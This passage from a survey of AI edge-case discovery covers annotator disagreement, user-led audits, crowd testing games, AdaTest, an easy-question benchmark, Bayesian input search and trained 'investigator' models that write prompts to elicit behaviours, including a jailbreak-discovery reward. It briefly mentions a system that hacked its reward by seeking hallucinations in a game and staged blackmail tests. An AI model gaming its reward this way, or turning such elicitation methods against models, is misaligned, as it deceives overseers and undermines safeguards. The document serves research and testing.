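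Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to explain the disagreement in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* by inferring each rater's unstated rules from the rater's labels. A program tags each text with the roughly ten concepts that fit it best, from a list of 483 that bear on safety, such as "ammunition". For each rater, a simple model then learns which concepts lead that rater to answer "unsafe", and predicts "safe" if none of them is present. When the raters were language models, the simple models predicted over 80% of their labels correctly. Applying the method to DICES showed that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they put first.

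Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement: a rater may have misunderstood the task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but when values differ, someone has to decide whose view to follow. Ambiguity and differences in values often overlap, since any rule about quoting would favour somebody's values.

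### Audits led by ordinary users

In jury learning, the person who designs the system still decides whom to consult and about what. Users sometimes notice problems that developers' tests miss. In 2020, Twitter users found that the site's automatic image cropping tended to focus on white faces, although Twitter had apparently tested it for racial bias and found none.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel that lets people without technical training examine a whole system. They tried it on Perspective, a widely used program from the company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Perspective was a natural candidate because when it rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* agreed.

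In the procedure that Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes, the user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic. IndieLabel uses these ratings, and those from the people who labelled the original data, to train a model in about 30 seconds that predicts the user's ratings of thousands of other comments. The user then picks a topic, looks at the comments on which Perspective and the predicted ratings disagree, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

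Seventeen people tested the tool and found problems that experts had already reported, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the communities they once targeted now use for themselves. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned altogether. Averaging their ratings would have hidden this disagreement, but separate reports preserve it.

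The tool compares Perspective with a prediction of what the user thinks, so some disagreements may come from errors in the prediction. Auditors need to read the comments before reporting them. Seventeen volunteers can show that a problem exists, but not how many people share their view of it.

IndieLabel is now open to the public, and Lam, Pan and colleagues explain in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that reports go to a public database of AI flaws. Its ratings from 0 to 4 suit a toxicity filter better than a chatbot, whose users want many different things. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system in which members of a community donate their real conversations with language models and record what they were trying to do and whether it worked. The community can then compare its members' successes and failures by theme and by type of user.

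### Cases near the boundary between two groups of people

A difference between two groups of people may not hold for the individuals in them. *Tribe or Not?* (Ahn, Yan and colleagues, 2021) presents TribalGram, a visual tool that helps an analyst check whether it does. The researchers demonstrated it on 3,100 tweets about gun policy by 2,256 people, whom earlier researchers had labelled liberal ("Blue") or conservative ("Red") based on the accounts they followed. Annotators scored each tweet on seven attributes, such as how strongly it appeals to fairness and how much in control the writer seems to feel ("dominance"). A classifier uses these scores to predict which group a tweet came from, and another program clusters similar tweets.

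A social psychologist used the tool to test her belief that the camps would differ in fairness and dominance. The overall pattern matched what she expected. But Red tweets varied widely on every attribute, and one called for a vote on laws to prevent gun violence. She concluded that the overall pattern was too general to describe the Red camp.

A researcher in language processing examined the boundary between the two camps by choosing a cluster with similar numbers of tweets from each and selecting those to which the classifier had given a probability near 0.5. Among the tweets it had classified correctly, Blue and Red differed only slightly, but in the same direction as the two camps as a whole. She then used the tool to find out why two tweets with very similar scores had been put in different camps, and it identified fairness as the deciding attribute. Ahn and colleagues call such borderline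 tweets "edge cases", though a classifier can give a tweet a probability near 0.5 without surprising anyone.

The tweets show how people write about guns, not what they expect of a model. To study expectations, an analyst could replace the attribute scores with people's recorded answers about a model and look for British users who answer like Americans. The evidence that TribalGram helps comes from interviews of about 90 minutes each with three experts, two of whom had also advised on what the tool should do.

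### Whose expectations should count

A developer who has kept every rating separate usually still needs one decision per input, such as whether to remove a comment. A common solution is to follow the majority of a few raters, which is cheap and filters out individuals' careless mistakes. Critics reply that it also discards the views of minorities. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, concludes that majority votes typically favour a Western, White, male perspective. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes a similar argument about distinguishing hateful posts from merely offensive ones.

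Jury learning answers this objection by requiring an explicit choice of whose judgments count. A majority vote also depends on such a choice, but the people who recruit the raters often make it without noticing. An explicit choice can still be unfair, since a developer could leave out the people whom a comment targets. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try others.

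Averaging within each group of people protects minorities better but can stereotype their members. In the reminder example, a system that used 6 May for every American would be wrong about one in ten. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, warns that such averages can harden the boundaries between groups, and that predictions based on sparse data may reflect stereotypes. Gordon and colleagues address these risks by modelling individuals, showing where each juror stands among people of the same background, and blocking juries for which the dataset has too few suitable people. The drop in error from 0.81 to 0.61 supports this approach. It requires some ratings from each person, though IndieLabel's 20 comments suggest that a small number can be enough.

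Another proposal is to have language models do the rating. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) tests three models on prompts adapted from DICES. Models can supply as many ratings as a tester wants, but those ratings don't record what any person expects.

Small panels are noisy as well. If a pool is evenly divided and a tester draws five people at random, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of them will agree, which looks like a consensus. Dividing the five by background makes the estimates even noisier. Asking more people about each input helps, and Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) estimated how many are needed in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly drew ratings from DICES to simulate two models, one that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and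 checked how many ratings it took to tell the models apart reliably.

When Pandita and colleagues compared the full spread of ratings, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 100 raters for each conversation. When they reduced each conversation to its most popular label, they needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters for each conversation. The best number of raters per item varied with the material. For the toxicity comments, one rater per comment worked best with majority labels. They also found that treating each rating as if it came from a new person makes results look more certain than they are, because the same rater brings the same habits to every item.

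With 100 raters per conversation, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations, which is far too few for a search. A tester could instead screen many inputs with predicted ratings, as IndieLabel does, and use large panels only for inputs where the predictions differ between groups.

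## Cases found by experts, crowds and test writers

A recorded expectation can reveal an edge case only if somebody supplies an input on which the model departs from it. People noticed many well-known edge cases by chance while working on something else. Other people searched for edge cases deliberately, sometimes for money and sometimes using a language model to suggest where to look.

### Surprises during research

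*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built or studied them. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, such as tests of whether a model will blackmail somebody, because Dharna and colleagues wanted behaviour that emerged while researchers were pursuing other goals.

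In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Go players learn early to play a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. In the second game, AlphaGo's "Move 37" was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move violated expectations about both what the program would do and what it should do. AlphaGo won the game, and players have since changed their minds about what it should do and now consider such a move reasonable.

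One less welcome surprise was a system that learned to seek out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game, which made it appear to be succeeding.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI. Their accounts show that it occurs in many branches of the field, but not how often, since researchers retell striking cases and forget the thousands of runs in which nothing odd happened. The accounts also have the same weakness as Knuth's note, because the researchers described what they had expected only after they were surprised.

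### Paying people to beat a model

An organisation that can't wait for accidents can pay people to find errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game for testing a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech, so that companies can keep their advertisements off them. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. Suppose exactly one in a thousand does, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. A random sample of 20,000 pages would then include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier would miss only about one of them. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages.

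A common shortcut is to check the pages about which the classifier is least certain. This finds more errors, but in places where the company already knew the classifier was weak. Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find the "unknown unknowns", cases in which the classifier is confident and wrong. These are edge cases for anyone who trusts its stated confidence. If a person adopts the classifier's stated confidence of 100% and the classifier is wrong, the signed gap is 1, the largest possible.

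The researchers needed several attempts to design a game that worked. At first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted human judges decided whether the classifier was wrong, so workers waited minutes or hours for the result. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's output immediately. But workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and a bonus that rose with the classifier's confidence, reaching 50 cents for a page that it got wrong with nearly 100% confidence.

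For comparison, the researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and checked the same number of random pages from each. The hate speech classifier got 9% of these pages wrong, compared with 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For a second classifier, which detects adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier had been 100% confident that an objectionable page was harmless. Most of the errors from the random check were near misses.

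The percentages make the game look somewhat more effective than it was. Workers could try many addresses against the classifier before submitting one, so the 27% is a share of the pages they submitted, not of all the pages they looked at.

The errors the workers found followed patterns that a program could learn. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to tell the two kinds of error in the workers' submissions apart, and it did well on submissions left out of its training. It did poorly on errors from the random check, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the ones the workers found. The two methods seem to find different weaknesses, so a tester has reason to use both.

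*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method that gives workers a more specific target. A program learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and workers look for cases that contradict a rule.

### A routine for reviewing decisions

A worker in such a game can choose any page on the web. A test pilot who has to decide when to overrule an automated system has to judge the decisions it actually makes. The US Army has long used "after-action reviews" to examine people's decisions in training, and researchers at Oregon State University adapted the method to AI. Their version has seven steps:

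1. A facilitator explains the setting.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the AI identifies what did happen.
5. The assessor describes why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what they learned from the decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

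In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether the routine helps people find faults. Their 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. They watched an AI lose a game based on *StarCraft II*. The replay stopped at two points, where each participant predicted the AI's next move, watched it, and then searched for problems in a diagram of the AI's forecasts.

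The diagrams contained ten known bugs, all based on errors the AI had really made, though the researchers exaggerated some that were hard to see. In one, the AI forecast that its opponent would gain two fighters of a certain type in the next round, when the opponent had only one building that could make them, at a rate of one per round. These bugs are departures from an expected reason, because the fault is in the forecasts behind a move and the move itself may look sensible.

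Participants were assigned by coin flip, 33 to the review routine and 32 to a version without it. Both versions used the same diagrams. The routine added questions about why the AI had acted as it did and what the participant would change. It also made participants finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and let them label the problems they found.

| | With the routine | Without it |
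|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten bugs found | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision: share of reports that matched a bug | 0.179 | 0.116 |

More people found each of the ten bugs with the routine than without it. Both groups wrote down a prediction before each move, so the improvement must come from something else in the routine. The experiment can't show which part, because the researchers introduced all the parts at once.

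Even with the routine, participants missed about three quarters of the bugs, and more than four fifths of their reports matched none of the ten. Some of those reports may still have been reasonable, because the researchers had told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." A participant who disliked the AI's strategy could therefore report a legal move.

### Tests that a language model drafts

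People can quickly tell whether a test is fair but are slow to think of new ones. Language models can quickly write hundreds of tests, but many are bad. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, a tool in which a language model writes tests and people judge them. Each test consists of an input and an expectation about how the model being tested should handle it. For a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, one test is that "I am a racial minority" should not be labelled negative. An expectation can also link two inputs, for example that "good" should get the same label with or without a full stop.

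A tester works in a loop:

1. The tester starts a topic, such as immigration, with a few tests, which the model may well pass.
2. A language model (GPT-3 in the original version) reads about seven tests from the topic and writes between 25 and 150 more. The tests that the model under examination fails worst tend to come last in the prompt, where they have the most influence.
3. AdaTest runs the new tests and ranks them by how badly the model fails.
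4. The tester looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. The loop then returns to the second step.

The tester's judgement matters because GPT-3 often gets the expectation wrong. It proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, for example, though most people would call it negative. (Automated prompt search goes further and generates and selects inputs without a person at each step.)

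Repeating the loop can turn a test that the model passes into one that it fails badly. One tester began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment program from Microsoft rated 0% likely to be positive. The tester kept accepting suggestions that raised that figure until they reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program rated 94% likely to be positive. Small changes in wording could also change the label. The program correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

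Ribeiro and Lundberg ran two experiments. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning tested two models and had eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which testers write their own tests, often from templates. AdaTest did worse in only one of the 80 combinations of person and task, by a single test.

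The second experiment had 24 participants with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that would be flagged as toxic by Perspective, the program that Lam and colleagues later audited. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed statements themselves and watched the score change. Everyone used the manual tool for five minutes and then AdaTest for ten, so practice may explain part of the gain, though probably not all of it.

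Participants also wrote tests from the opposing political perspective. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked six more people whether they could imagine posting the statements representing their own side. These raters approved statements about twice as often when the author shared their politics. People are evidently poor at guessing what another group considers normal, so a team of like-minded testers will write unrealistic tests for other groups, even with a good tool.

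Difficulty finding more failures is also weak evidence that few remain. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a model that earlier testers had repaired with AdaTest until further failures became hard to find. A new tool called CoDev soon uncovered about five more kinds of failure for each concept those testers had worked on.

AdaVision, from *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), extends the method to programs that classify or describe images. Its users found significantly more failures than users of a version that did not adapt to earlier results. AdaTest++, from *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), extends the method by showing testers a map of the topics they have covered and letting them answer "Not sure" when they judge an output. This answer helps because testers who have to choose between pass and fail may record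 an expectation they don't really hold.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

The car-wash question spread because it is easy and the wrong answers look absurd. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, turned questions of this kind into a test. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, began with failures that people had shared on social media. They identified 23 separate abilities, such as counting objects in a picture or reversing a string of letters, and wrote new questions for each. Every question, or "seed", had to meet three criteria:

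- Simplicity: people can easily explain the task and the failure.
- Relatability: people can solve it by common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
- Shock value: a failure by a leading model looks absurd, given what else the model can do.

One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The reviewers judged shock value by their own expectations, and nobody asked ordinary users to predict how a model would do.

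A seed also had to produce at least one wrong answer when each of five models tried it four times. The researchers found 321 such seeds and tried to write four variants of each, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture while keeping the task the same. Each variant had to cause at least one failure too. They couldn't find four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 "families" of five prompts.

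Four people then solved each seed independently, with pen and paper but no calculator, internet search or AI. They answered 80.3% correctly and typically needed a minute and a half. The researchers used these answers in the first of two filters:

| Stage | Families left |
|---|---|
| Seeds with four variants | 315 |
| After removing seeds that fewer than three of the four people solved | 251 |
| After an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task | 136 |

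The audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human check. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, leaving 544 prompts in families of four. More than half of the prompts include an image. Even carefully written easy questions often have faults, so a failure that looks absurd can come from a bad question.

#### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues wanted to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably, and used two measures for this. Suppose a model answers a prompt *n* times and *c* of the answers are right. Draw *k* of the *n* answers at random. Then:

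- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* is right: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* are right: C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. With *k* = 1, both measures equal the share of right answers, *c*/*n*.

The researchers drew six samples per prompt and set *k* to 4. Suppose a model gets five of the six right, a single-try success rate of 83%. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four answers. Every choice includes at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 1. In five of the 15, all four answers are right, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

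The researchers multiply the pass^4 values of a family's four prompts to get the chance that all 16 answers are right. If 23 of the model's 24 answers are correct, three prompts have a pass^4 of 1 and the fourth has 1/3, so the family's result is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. "Family pass@4" is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right.

They tested 18 models. Five of them show the range:

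| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores less than seven percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points below when all 16 answers have to be right. Part of the difference comes from refusals, which count as failures. If refusals and a few technical failures counted as correct, Claude's score for getting all 16 right would be 67.4%.

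Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that always fails one prompt in a family and always solves the other three still gets full marks for "at least one of 16". About half of the shortfall in the last column, averaged over the models, comes from prompts that a model failed in all six samples. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are especially stable, so retrying a prompt it failed would seldom help. On single prompts, its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, which means that it practically never solves about eleven prompts and gives inconsistent results on few others.

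#### One failure says little about its neighbours

If a model failed a prompt because it lacked an ability, it should also tend to fail the variants, which require the same ability. Kelly and colleagues tested this by calculating the result expected for a family if failures on its four prompts were unrelated. For Gemini 4 Carbon, pass^4 on single prompts averages 93.8%, so the expected result is 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual result was 80.5%. Across the twelve best models, the actual result was 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than expected, so failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing its variants. In most families with any failure, the model failed just one prompt.

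Different models often fail on the same variant of a prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers out of a possible 108, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11 out of 324. Something about that variant other than the ability that the researchers used to define the family causes the failures. A tester who finds an edge case therefore can't assume that similar-looking inputs belong to the same slice.

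A judge model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and a second judge model found nearly the same share. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved a familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking the detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Giving models more time to reason helped with text but hardly at all with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families fell from 97.5% at high reasoning effort to 55.1% at low effort on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

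### Whether models fail where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge difficulty partly by what they find hard themselves. This would work well if models failed on the same questions as people. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that, across several families of language models, questions that are easy for people are generally easier for models too. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions that users could rely on them to answer correctly. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, describes a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do.

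Current models and people find different things hard on the questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following seed questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). Model accuracy was highest on the mathematical and rule-following questions, at 98%, and lowest on vision, at 83%. Across 19 of the narrower abilities, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

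#### How the choice of questions affects the correlation

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made some model fail, which could by itself produce a negative correlation, so this result does not mean that models are generally weak where people are strong. In an invented example, people solve 95% of ordinary questions in both arithmetic and picture-reading, while models solve 99.9% of the arithmetic and 90% of the pictures. A researcher can find plenty of ordinary picture questions that models fail on, and people will still solve about 95% of those. To make models fail at arithmetic, the researcher has to write long, fiddly questions, and people may solve only 75% of them. People would then appear worse at arithmetic, where models are stronger, than at pictures, though they are equally good at both on ordinary questions.

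The human errors fit this explanation. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to mistakes by the person rather than faults in the question. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. The ban on tools made such careless mistakes more likely.

The selection also removed many questions that both people and models find easy, and questions that the researchers thought too hard for people. Including both kinds would raise the correlation. In addition, the human figures cover all 315 seeds, while the figures for the 18 models cover only the 136 that passed the filters.

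However, some of the pattern is probably real. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody chose the questions to make those models fail. The five models used to select seeds also showed the same order across all 315. The safest reading is that current models have a weakness in vision, but the −0.64 can't be applied to everyday questions.

#### Errors that people and models share

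In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study of causal reasoning, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found a much closer match between people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday events, each with a choice of two endings. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models tended to choose "warmer". Overall, people chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

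The descriptions fell into 11 categories, each with two versions, one asking for the outcome and one for the cause. Across these 22 versions, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, preferred the right ending. Irrelevant details affected both people and the model. For instance, 79% of people realised that coffee standing on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% realised the same about stew.

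To check that people weren't just being careless, the researchers recruited 70 more participants and later repeated questions they had got wrong. Results on the two attempts correlated at 0.60, which means many errors were stable.

The 0.89 figure is for the model that matched people best, and it compares whole categories. Within a category, the match on individual questions was only moderate. Stronger models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, largely because they avoided mistakes that people make, while Gemma-4-12b was correct 61% of the time. As models improve, people's mistakes may therefore become a poorer guide to models' mistakes on tasks like these.

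LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied what kinds of mistakes people and models make, rather than how often they make them. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to the correct rule, and a program checked whether the changed rule produced that answer. They found a matching rule for about half of the wrong answers, both for people and for models. In both cases, the changed rules were often too simple or fitted only some of the examples. This suggests that people and models can make similar mistakes, but it doesn't show that they fail on the same puzzles.

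The two correlations are compatible. Kelly and colleagues tested mostly newer and stronger models, often on images, with questions they had selected because models failed them. Studdiford and Lupyan used short texts and took their figure from a model weaker than most people at the task. Neither study gives a general rule for predicting where a model will fail from what people find difficult.

People who search by hand also miss errors that they share with the model. A tester who believes that the soup will get warmer won't notice anything wrong when a model agrees. Checking questions on several people doesn't solve the problem if most of them make the same mistake. Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least three of four people solved, so their check would have removed such a question.

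## Automated search for single inputs

In an automated search, someone names a behaviour that users wouldn't expect, such as a Russian reply to an English question, and a program looks for inputs that produce it. People who search by hand start from the inputs instead, trying one after another to see what happens.

The inputs also have to be plausible. A string of random characters might well make a model answer in Russian, but no user would type it and few people would have any expectation about the reply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an effect back to its possible causes, takes both requirements into account:

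p(input | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | input) × p(input)

The left side is the probability that a particular input produced an observed case of the behaviour. The first factor on the right is how often the model shows the behaviour on that input, and the second is how common the input is. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the formula leaves out a constant factor that is the same for every input.

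Suppose a piece of gibberish draws a Russian reply 90% of the time and an ordinary question does so 2% of the time, but users are a billion times more likely to type the question. The gibberish is 45 times as likely to draw a Russian reply, but dividing a billion by 45 shows that any given Russian reply is still about 22 million times more likely to have come from the question. A search that scored inputs only by how often they draw a Russian reply would return the gibberish.

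### Confident mistakes in image classifiers

In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) applied this formula to image classifiers, searching for images that a classifier would rate with a chosen level of confidence. In one of their examples, a classifier tells corgis from loaves of bread, and a tester wants an image that it rates as 50% corgi and 50% bread. The tester could alter the pixels of any picture until the classifier gave that rating, but such a picture would practically never occur in real use. Including p(input) in the formula makes the search favour realistic pictures that get the same rating.

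Hardly any image has exactly the target confidence, so a search that accepted only exact matches would have nothing to guide it toward the target. The program therefore gives partial weight to near misses. An image with confidence *c*, when the target is *t*, gets the weight exp(−(*c* − *t*)²/2σ²), with σ set to 0.05. If the target is 100%, an image at 95% gets 61% of the full weight and an image at 80% gets 0.03%. The program proposes a small change to the current image, such as moving an object, and tends to accept changes that raise the product of this weight and p(input). Over many steps, it visits images roughly in proportion to that product.

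Booth and colleagues looked for mistakes by removing one kind of object from the images the search could produce. If no scene contains a sphere, every confident report of a sphere is wrong. The classifier was 97.1% confident that one scene of cubes and cylinders contained a sphere. A saliency method highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers deleted it, the confidence fell to 0.1%.

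An ordinary test set contained few confident mistakes. The classifier confidently contradicted the label on 84 of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The researchers relabelled those 84 by hand and found that 60 of the original labels were wrong, which left 24 real mistakes.

The results depend on what the searcher takes p(input) to be. For digits and clothing, Booth and colleagues used trained image generators. With a generator that makes blurry images, the search found many images that the classifier rated about equally likely to be either of two digits. With a sharper generator it found almost none, either because the search was failing or because the classifier is seldom uncertain about sharp images. To find out which, the researchers trained a second classifier to be uncertain, and the search found sharp, ambiguous images for all ten pairs of digits they tried. This showed that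 the search worked and that the first classifier was seldom uncertain about sharp images. Without a check like this, an empty search is only weak evidence that no such inputs exist.

The method works only when a fairly short list of numbers can describe each image. The same group later adapted it to robots. *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* (Gordon, 2021) describes a navigation robot that turned out to pass very close to obstacles, which is risky if its sensors are inaccurate. A test that checked only whether the robot reached its goal would have missed this behavior.

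### Models trained to write prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the "investigator", to read a description of the wanted response and write a prompt to elicit it. Most of the searching happens once, during training, because a new random search through all possible prompts for each behaviour would be far too slow.

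In the simplest version, the wanted response is an exact piece of text, *y*. The investigator writes prompts *x* with probability *q*(*x* | *y*), and training tries to maximise

average of [ log *p*(*y* | *x*) − β₁ log *q*(*x* | *y*) + β₂ log *p*(*x*) ]

where *p* stands for probabilities under the model being investigated, which was mostly Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely. The second rewards variety, since it is largest for prompts that the investigator seldom writes. The third rewards fluent text over gibberish.

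If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the expression equals log *p*(*y*) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the investigator's prompts are from the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The divergence is zero only when the two match, so the best possible investigator draws its prompts in exactly those proportions. But *p*(*x*) here is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt as text, and a prompt can be fluent even if no user would ask it.

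The training has four stages:

1. The researchers run the model on a large set of prompts and save each prompt with its response.
2. They swap the two and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
3. The investigator writes several prompts for each response, and the researchers train it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
4. They repeat the third stage, with a penalty for prompts that the investigator from earlier rounds would have written.

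The fourth stage exists because, after the third, the investigator often uses only one strategy. For example, to get the words "over the lazy dog", it learns to write "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog", even though "The quick brown fox jumps" would also work. In one experiment, a measure of the prompts' diversity fell from 0.90 after the second stage to 0.40 after the third, then rose to 1.43 when the researchers combined four rounds.

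A prompt that tells the model to repeat some words is fluent and effective, but it isn't an edge case, because people expect the model to comply. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude such prompts, so a searcher has to add the condition that the prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues added a judge model to search for behaviours described in words. In one test, the investigator wrote 25 prompts for each of 3,600 common misconceptions, aiming to make the model endorse it. At least one prompt worked for 85% of the misconceptions. The figure was 82% for an investigator that had been through only the first two stages, so the later stages added little here. These figures don't show how often the model misinforms people, because one success in 25 attempts was enough to count.

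One of the misconceptions is that the colour red angers bulls. When the investigator asked about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use, the model replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to attack, which is a real error in answer to a reasonable question. Another is that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. Here the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued in the same style, mentioning an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. Most readers would take that exchange for fiction and not find it odd. The judge was also the same small model that was being investigated, which is another reason to treat the 85% with caution.

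### A training signal for rare behaviours

An investigator can learn only if some of its prompts score better than others. If a prompt produces a behaviour in one reply out of 1,000, a trainer who draws 100 replies will usually miss it. A prompt that produces it twice as often will usually score zero as well, so training can't favour that prompt.

Transluce, the non-profit research lab behind WeirdChat, developed a way round this problem, the propensity bound. In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, explains that the trainer samples replies from a separate "proposal" model, which gives a smoother reward. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) sets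 out the formula, the reward for a prompt *x* is

*R* = λ*S*(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

The reply *y* is sampled from the proposal model *q*, which shows the behaviour more readily than the original model *p*. *S* is the judge's score, and λ sets how much that score counts. The last two terms correct for sampling from *q* instead of *p*, and lower the reward if *p* would hardly ever write that reply.

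The average of *R* is a lower bound because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log average over *p* of e^(λ*S*) = log average over *q* of [e^(λ*S*) × *p*/*q*] ≥ average over *q* of [λ*S* + log *p* − log *q*]

If *S* is 0 for replies that show the behaviour and very negative for all others, the left side is the logarithm of the behaviour's frequency. With a more gradual score, replies that partly show the behaviour also count.

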